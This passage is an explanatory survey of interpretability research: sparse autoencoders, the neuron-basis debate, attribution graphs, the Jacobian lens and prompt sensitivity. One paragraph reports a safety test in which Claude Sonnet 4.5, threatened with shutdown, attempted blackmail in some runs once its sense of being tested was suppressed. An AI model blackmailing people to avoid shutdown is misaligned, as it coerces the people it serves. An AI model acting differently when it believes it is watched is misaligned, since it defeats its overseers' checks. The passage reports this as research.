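These directions are 120 degrees apart. The reading for each colour is the sum of the two neurons' activations, each multiplied by the colour's corresponding number, with negative sums set to zero. If only red is present, the activations are (1, 0). The sums are 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue, so the reading is exactly right. If red and green are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). The sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which gives the right colours at half their strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), as they are when no colour is present. Two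 neurons can therefore store these three features reliably only if the colours seldom occur together.

The first neuron is confusing on its own, because a value of −0.5 could mean green or blue, and a value of 0.5 could mean weak red or strong red with another colour. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and a space of that size can hold far more than 768 directions that are all nearly perpendicular to one another.

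Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Two features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular, so they don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. Finding a polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a model has run out of dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

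If the two hypotheses are right, every list of activations *h* is approximately a sum of a few feature directions, and the problem is to recover those directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with a small second network. Its encoder turns *h* into a much longer list of feature activations *f*, and its decoder tries to rebuild *h* from them:

*f* = ReLU(W_e *h* + b_e)

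*ĥ* = W_d *f* + b_d.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_d is the direction that one feature adds. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, record its activations, and adjust the autoencoder's weights to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ_i f_i.

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature. The researcher chooses λ, and a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

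The colours show why the penalty is necessary. The activations (0.5, 0.87) are the sum of red at strength 1 and green at strength 1. Red 2, green 2 and blue 1 give the same sum, because equal amounts of the three colours cancel out. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for the one with two colours and 5λ for the one with three, so training favours the one with two. Some newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest few features on each token.

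A researcher then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose logits it raises. In 2023, an Anthropic team broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In 2024, the company applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes a consensus in the field that researchers have to move beyond the neuron as their unit of analysis.

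### Known faults of learned features

Some reconstruction error comes from the training objective. With λ = 0.1, the lowest loss for a red feature whose true strength is 1 comes at a strength of 0.95, because the small shortfall adds less reconstruction error than it removes in penalty. The errors in practice were much larger. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that passing a model's residual stream through one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. That estimate was for one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit of features requires several.

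Learned features are also subject to feature splitting, in which one feature becomes several when a researcher trains a larger dictionary on the same activations. For example, a feature for "red" may become separate features for scarlet and crimson. Both dictionaries can be accurate, and there is no obvious size at which to stop, so researchers can't say how many features a layer has independently of the dictionary they use.

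The results also depend on the random numbers that start the training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests this on transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Many of the learned features closely matched single neurons. They were active when the neuron was, and read and wrote in nearly the same directions. The rest varied from one training run to the next and did not match how the layer's output changes with small changes in its input. Still, the learned features represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron did.

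A feature that is easy to label isn't necessarily a good explanation, because sparse autoencoders also produce plausible-looking features for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a related problem. What activates a feature depends on the encoder, what the feature adds depends on the decoder, and the two can diverge in ordinary training. A feature can then have the expected direction and still mislead researchers about cause and effect. Sparse autoencoders also have a mixed record at best on practical tasks, and *Methodological disaster zone* notes that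 they did worse than simple baselines on one benchmark.

A direction may also lack a fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that produced four different behaviours when added to a model's activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered the model towards one task but together steered it towards an unrelated one. A label attached to a direction at one strength may therefore not hold at another, whether the direction is a neuron's output or a learned feature. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show that models ordinarily use directions this way.

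### The October essay

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field gave up on neurons because of a mistake, which Cammarata had helped make when he studied InceptionV1 with Olah at OpenAI. The idea of superposition was introduced with a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of that kind. He also now thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay.

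He then retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of those in the new network's last layer were. Versions of the new network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger versions had several for particular kinds of car. These results are important evidence against the superposition account, which predicts that a network with too few neurons will represent unrelated things with the same neuron. They also mean that neurons split into more specific ones as size increases, much as learned features do.

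For language models the essay's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Neurons in such models differ slightly from those in GPT-2. Each one calculates two weighted sums of the residual stream *x* and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*).

SiLU is close to zero when its input is very negative, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of the second factor determines whether the neuron adds its output vector to the stream or subtracts it. Cammarata calls these two directions the neuron's poles and assesses each separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about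 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

He thinks most of the apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to detect one pattern early in training and later picks up related ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The 90% figure is imprecise because, as Cammarata says himself, it depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure, since a neuron with an unrelated job at each pole counts as two clean poles. Recursive generalization is hard to refute from the final model, because almost any two things are related if one allows enough intermediate steps. Watching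 neurons grow during training, as he did, is a better test. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that sparse autoencoders could break some of that network's polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts, but this doesn't settle the matter, because an autoencoder might separate the offshoots of one idea just as well as an arbitrary mixture.

### Tests on language models

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), makes claims that are easier to check. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token raised the model's loss, the standard measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. This helps because a neuron's weak activations are also the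 hardest to explain.

To find out what the remaining activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused each one and which later neurons it affected. They grouped activations with similar causes and effects into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron is mostly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

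AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron and tested it. One neuron, for example, fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about wealth inequality. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating an ablated neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus.

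The 73% figure is more impressive. Random text is an easy comparison because most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado. Telling the passages that activate the neuron from passages about neighbouring states would be much harder.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows post of 23 November, focuses on what a neuron adds rather than what activates it. Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, a technique for finding the words that a model is poised to output, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged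 by its inputs, and an automated description of when it is active doesn't mention John, but it adds "John" in both cases.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

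The 1% figure concerns a narrower question than the one that made people give up on neurons. A neuron that is active for unrelated reasons on two different prompts doesn't count against the result as long as it contributes only one concept on each. The figure is still useful because the rest of the model receives only the neuron's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers used neurons chosen this way to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

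### Is superposition still a problem?

The best argument for using learned features holds even if each neuron responds to only one concept. All the MLP layers write to the same residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons (32 layers of 14,336), but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 directions in the stream can be perpendicular to each other, so the neurons' output vectors have to overlap.

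Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that overlapping directions can produce a strong connection between two units even when the units are never active together or the connection makes the model worse. The strength of a connection is the product of what one unit writes and what a later unit reads. They call these misleading connections interference weights, and they trained a one-layer transformer to study them. Anthropic researchers had already found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens. The 2026 paper came out in August, before the essay, and also holds that neurons are polysemantic. But even if Cammarata is right about every neuron, someone reading the connections would still find many that look meaningful and do nothing.

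Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would cause too much noise, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method that breaks a model's parameters into components and found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. This position seems the most plausible at present, though much of the case for it comes from toy models and general argument.

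Others have criticised the new measurements. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. Within each family of dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers), larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
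|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Nobody can read the descriptions of 286,000 neurons for a single token, even if each description is clear. An explanation of one answer has to pick out the few neurons that matter for that answer, as the circuit methods do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* cites an encouraging 2026 result that, in some settings, circuits of neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits of learned features.

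inneratom-ai also recounted the Goodfire result. The 92.2% left out the shared expert, a part of each layer that processes every token. With it included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all of them together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this on Goodfire's model and warns that it may not apply there. None of this tests the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

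testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants to know which texts the Goodfire results are based on. The post proposes repeating the tests on nonsense, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and on patterns that the model can only learn from the prompt itself. A neuron that is clean on ordinary web text might not be clean on these. Some of the criticism in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* is harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the leading models' inner workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%.

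### When one unit responds to different things in different prompts

Suppose the "John" neuron appears in the circuits for two prompts, one about passwords and one about the Gospels. Its output vector is the same in both, so swapping its activation between the prompts can change only how much "John" it adds. An explanation in neurons therefore needs only one description of the neuron's effect, but two of what activates it. If researchers compare the circuits by edge overlap, they will probably find different connections into the neuron, though the connections out of it may be the same.

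The Colorado neuron is harder to explain. If its second mode has different causes and effects, a circuit that only lists the neuron doesn't show which mode was active, and a score averaged over prompts mixes the two. Researchers have to trace the neuron's connections on the particular prompt. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead groups the texts that activate a neuron and describes each group separately. For one neuron, it found a group of uses related to causation and another related to prepositions. Activation strength may also help. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* finds that even neurons strongly linked to one concept are polysemantic, but that different concepts tend to activate them at different strengths, with little overlap. If that is right, a change of wording that only weakens a neuron's activation could move it into another concept's range.

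Learned features are supposed to remove this problem by giving each meaning its own unit. If a feature still responds to unrelated things, the dictionary may be too small, and a researcher can train a larger one. But a larger dictionary can split a feature by wording, so that two phrasings of a question activate different features even if the model treats them alike. A researcher can check whether the difference persists by retraining the autoencoder from a different random start. This check is unnecessary for neurons, which are the same in every analysis of a given model.

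Neurons can be tied to small details of the text. The neuron for "the 1%" fires on the percent sign, which is missing from a prompt that says "the one percent". If the model handles both phrases equally well, something other than that neuron's activation must represent the meaning in the second phrase, and an explanation that relies on the neuron will cover only "the 1%".

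## What has been traced inside large production models?

Anthropic's researchers can look inside the company's own products, which outsiders can't. In March 2025 they published traces of individual answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released five months earlier. The traces use learned features as their units. In July 2026 they published a different method, which finds the words a model is poised to output and applies the same calculation to every prompt.

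### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for producing attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

The method starts with a transcoder. Because a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, researchers can run it in place of the layer, which they can't do with a sparse autoencoder. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With *x_l* for the stream at layer *l*, the feature activations *a_l* and the predicted MLP output *ŷ_l* are

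*a_l* = JumpReLU(E_l *x_l*)

*ŷ_l* = D_{1→l} *a_1* + D_{2→l} *a_2* + … + D_{l→l} *a_l*.

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training balances the prediction error against a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

A copy of a model that runs on transcoder features only roughly approximates the original. For an 18-layer research model, the copy's top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

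To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the copy. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add these differences to the copy as error terms. They also fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at the values the original model computed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match does not show that the features are right, because the error terms would produce it with any set of features.

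With the attention weights fixed, features affect one another linearly. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

A(*s*→*t*) = *a_s* · w(*s*→*t*),

the activation of *s* times the total weight of all the direct routes from *s* to *t*. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", and that an error term adds 1. The "Austin" feature then receives 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3, and the graph explains two thirds of it. Error terms have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace the remaining third any further back.

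The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes that most influence the output, typically a tenth of them, but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group related features by hand. The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by changing the features' activations in that model.

### From Dallas to Austin

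Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues built, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from the Dallas features to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

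The researchers tested the two-step route in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for outputting a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to find the features that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain that answer. Some replacements that were not US states needed stronger activation to change the output, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the same circuit.

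### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a line that ended in "habit". In another test, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and activated a feature for "green", trying each token position in turn. Only the change at the line break affected the last word. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder had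 no features for the planned words in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan.

Where the model stores its plan matters for prompts that differ only in formatting. Lindsey and colleagues found in several cases that the model stored important information on line breaks, full stops and other punctuation. In a prompt without the line break, the model would have to store the same information elsewhere, if it computed it at all.

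### A graph for one prompt

All the published cases come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method worked well, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even these accounts capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The error terms and attention weights are specific to a single prompt, so if someone adds a comma, researchers have to build a new graph and compare it with the old one.

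They made one such comparison with a prompt asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so the graphs look more different than the underlying activations do. The experiments support a shared mechanism, since features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt made the model output a suitable synonym in each language. But the researchers had to activate these features at about four to six times their normal strength, which makes the result less convincing.

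Feature splitting can also make graphs differ. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model outputs the word.

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why the model attends to particular words. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model presumably attends to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt", but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" is connected to the output "Sally". For the same reason, a graph doesn't show how the model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question. For the Mary prompt, a graph of this kind would probably connect "Mary" to "Mary" and leave out the role of the S-inhibition heads, which change where later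 heads attend.

Unusual formatting also makes tracing harder. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Even on ordinary prompts, the corrected copy may not work like the original. When they made the same small changes to both, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

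Researchers outside Anthropic can now try the method. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented it and that open software is available for small models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens is a simpler way to look inside a model. It uses the output matrix to turn the residual stream at a middle layer into token scores, as if the model ended there. It works reasonably well in late layers but poorly in earlier ones, which represent the same concepts along different directions. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues corrects for this difference.

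A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one list changes when each number in another list changes slightly. Here it relates the stream at layer *l* and position *t* to the final stream at the same position or a later one, *t′*. Gurnee and colleagues calculate it for all such pairs of positions on 1,000 prompts and take the average:

J_l = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_l,t over *t*, *t′* ≥ *t* and prompts.

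To read a stream *h*, they multiply it by J_l and then apply the model's usual output steps, with W_U as the output matrix:

lens(*h*) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l *h*)).

The result is a ranked list of the tokens that *h* would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later. Each token in the vocabulary also has a lens vector at each layer, which is a direction in the stream.

A Jacobian from one prompt would mix the model's general tendency to output a word with how that prompt uses the concept. Averaging Jacobians across prompts is meant to isolate the general tendency. An attribution graph is specific to one prompt, whereas the lens uses the same matrices for every prompt, so its readings from two wordings are directly comparable. But the lens does not show how the model computed what it detects.

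When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a representation of "spider" appears in its middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this representation, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the residual stream lay along the "spider" and "ant" vectors and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest unchanged. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

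The "spider" vector might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would be little evidence of intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, which suggests the model represents the animal before it has the answer.

### A small workspace

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens vectors pick out a special part of the model's activations, which they call the J-space. At each layer, it consists of every sum of a small number of lens vectors, usually up to 25, with positive weights. In the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5, roughly 25 lens vectors are active at a time. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

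They compare this to the global workspace theory of consciousness, in which many specialised brain processes run in parallel and a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. The testable part of the comparison is that J-space should matter far more than its small size suggests, and only for some tasks.

In one test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into the part inside the J-space, which held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Replacing the J-space part with another item's put that item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest, with both changes scaled to the same size.

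In another, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers exchanged the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" across the question:

| Task | Usual output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
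| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar across eight passages. The lens had shown the language's name about as often in tasks the swap affected as in tasks it didn't. A word's appearance in the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model used that word for its answer.

The contents of the J-space also depend on what the prompt asks for. When the model only had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, the lens showed no numbers, although the model broke its lines in about the right place. When the prompt asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the model's answer.

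Instructions to keep something in mind had a similar effect, but the effect depended on the phrasing. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was among its top lens words. Telling the model to ignore a concept gave much lower readings for that concept than telling it to focus on it, though still higher than not mentioning it. "Don't think about" suppressed the concept less than "ignore" did, and just mentioning the concept could raise its readings almost as much as asking the model to focus on it.

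### What happened when they removed it

To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was already likely to output next, to avoid simply blocking the answer. With the widest band, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell from nearly perfect to near zero.

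The ablation had almost no effect on multiple-choice exams, judging whether a text is positive or negative, or finding an answer in a passage. Summaries, translations and analogies became worse than those of the intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the text then stored the intermediate results. Answer length could explain some of this pattern, since errors accumulate in longer text, but the ablation also nearly eliminated correct answers to the two-step questions, even though those answers are short.

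The researchers also used the lens on a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Early in the prompt, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the vectors for such words, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

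### What outside reviewers made of it

Anthropic published several invited commentaries on the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Dehaene and Naccache, the two neuroscientists whose version of workspace theory inspired much of the work, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. But they point out that the model largely lacks the recurrent activity that sustains the brain's workspace. They also ask whether content enters the J-space abruptly, as their theory predicts for the brain.

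Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a numerical blend of two countries' names. In early layers, the activations shifted smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply at a threshold. Real prompts don't contain blended words, but the result shows that a small change in the input can have a large effect in later layers.

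In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, assesses the paper's technical claims. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory and that the lens gives approximate access to it. He expects the lens to help auditors come up with hypotheses but not to confirm them, and predicts many false positives. He offers no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain.

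He is also sceptical about the blackmail result. Removing the vectors for "fake" and "test" might just stop the model from writing such words. Since each word it writes affects what it writes next, that alone could change its decision. The experiment would then show little about what the model represented before it started writing.

With two junior researchers, Nanda repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a lens averaged over only 25 prompts. The results were mixed:

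- Swapping lens vectors changed what the model reported, but only weakly.
- Instructions to keep a concept in mind worked moderately well.
- Tests in which the model answers in one language while the lens shows words in another succeeded.
- The division into groups of layers was similar to Anthropic's but less clean.
- The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to errors in the replication or to a weaker model.

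On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate step had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose vectors are closely related. The results therefore don't show that Qwen takes two steps. The replication supports the existence of something like the J-space in another company's model, but it gives much less support to the detailed account.

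The same team also looked at ambiguous text. After "the drummer boy marched in line" and a line break, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean", and soon afterwards "song" or "poem". These tokens were especially common on punctuation and line breaks. When the team pushed the activations away from them, the model recognised puns and rhymes less often. The team calls this result preliminary and notes that such interventions can simply disrupt a model. If it holds up, a trivial-looking line break can affect what kind of text the model takes a prompt to be.

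### Better lenses and the Circuits Updates

The lens covers only concepts named by a single token, so "prompt injection", for example, shows up as two separate words. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. It finds little in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this is because of the model or a flaw in the lens.

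In a short October 2026 note on work in progress at Anthropic, published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens, an improved version of the original lens. The original gives every token position in its sample equal weight, although some positions add mostly noise. For the J++ lens, they sort the activations at each layer into clusters, calculate a Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings.

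They also filter out spurious tokens and, following another variant called the R-lens, change how gradients pass backwards through the model. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of lenses, describes cleaner readings in early layers as the R-lens's main advantage. The J++ lens is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the original.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the newer lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. They ask readers to treat the note's results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes for a few minutes at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Still, the improvement suggests that the original lens missed some steps. If that lens shows a concept for one wording of a question but not for another, the model may have represented the concept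 both times.

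## How much do answers still depend on irrelevant prompt details?

A missing comma in the Mary prompt should not affect the correct answer. When such a detail does change a model's output, researchers call it prompt sensitivity. In the best models, these details now shift average scores much less than they did in 2023, but they still change individual answers fairly often.

### Formatting in 2023

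In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts. They varied the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation and spacing around them, and the numbering of answer options. For each of 53 tasks they drew ten formats at random and calculated the spread, the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points.

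One tiny change, adding a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::", raised accuracy on one task from 7.6% to 63.8%. The effects followed no obvious pattern. When the researchers made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the order were random. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. In a wider search over 320 formats, GPT-3.5's accuracy had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum spread of 56.

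### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested more recent models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers dozens of school and university subjects. They made four kinds of change:

- Word-level changes: typos, missing function words, split or merged words, and extra spaces.
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
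- Augmentation: an added persona, emotional appeal or explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing: a reworded question, written by GPT-4o.

A change counted as preserving the meaning if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained the information needed to find it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest word-level changes and passed all but five (99.8%). The failures came from changes such as splitting the words in "greater than". Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 94% of a smaller sample.

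The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
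| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

Each figure is for the worst change in its group, and the last column averages these four worst cases. A typical change has a smaller effect. For Claude Opus 4.5, the six word-level changes lower its score by 3.2 points on average, about half the figure in the table.

The typos are also heavy, since every word has a 50% chance of getting one. Misspelling half the words in a question may not change its answer, but it is hardly an irrelevant detail, and Romanou and colleagues did not measure how much it slows or misleads people. The change most like a missing comma is probably the extra space around punctuation marks, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.2 points.

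GPT-5's larger drop of 3.7 points may not be due to this change in particular, because its score fell by at least 3.5 points with each of the twelve changes outside the padding group and barely fell with padding. A loss that uniform might come from some other difference between the runs, and one run per prompt isn't enough to rule this out.

Writing out its reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, reducing its average loss under three of the word-level changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points. On programming problems, the word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% because the model copied the broken words into its code. The logic was often still right, but the programs didn't run.

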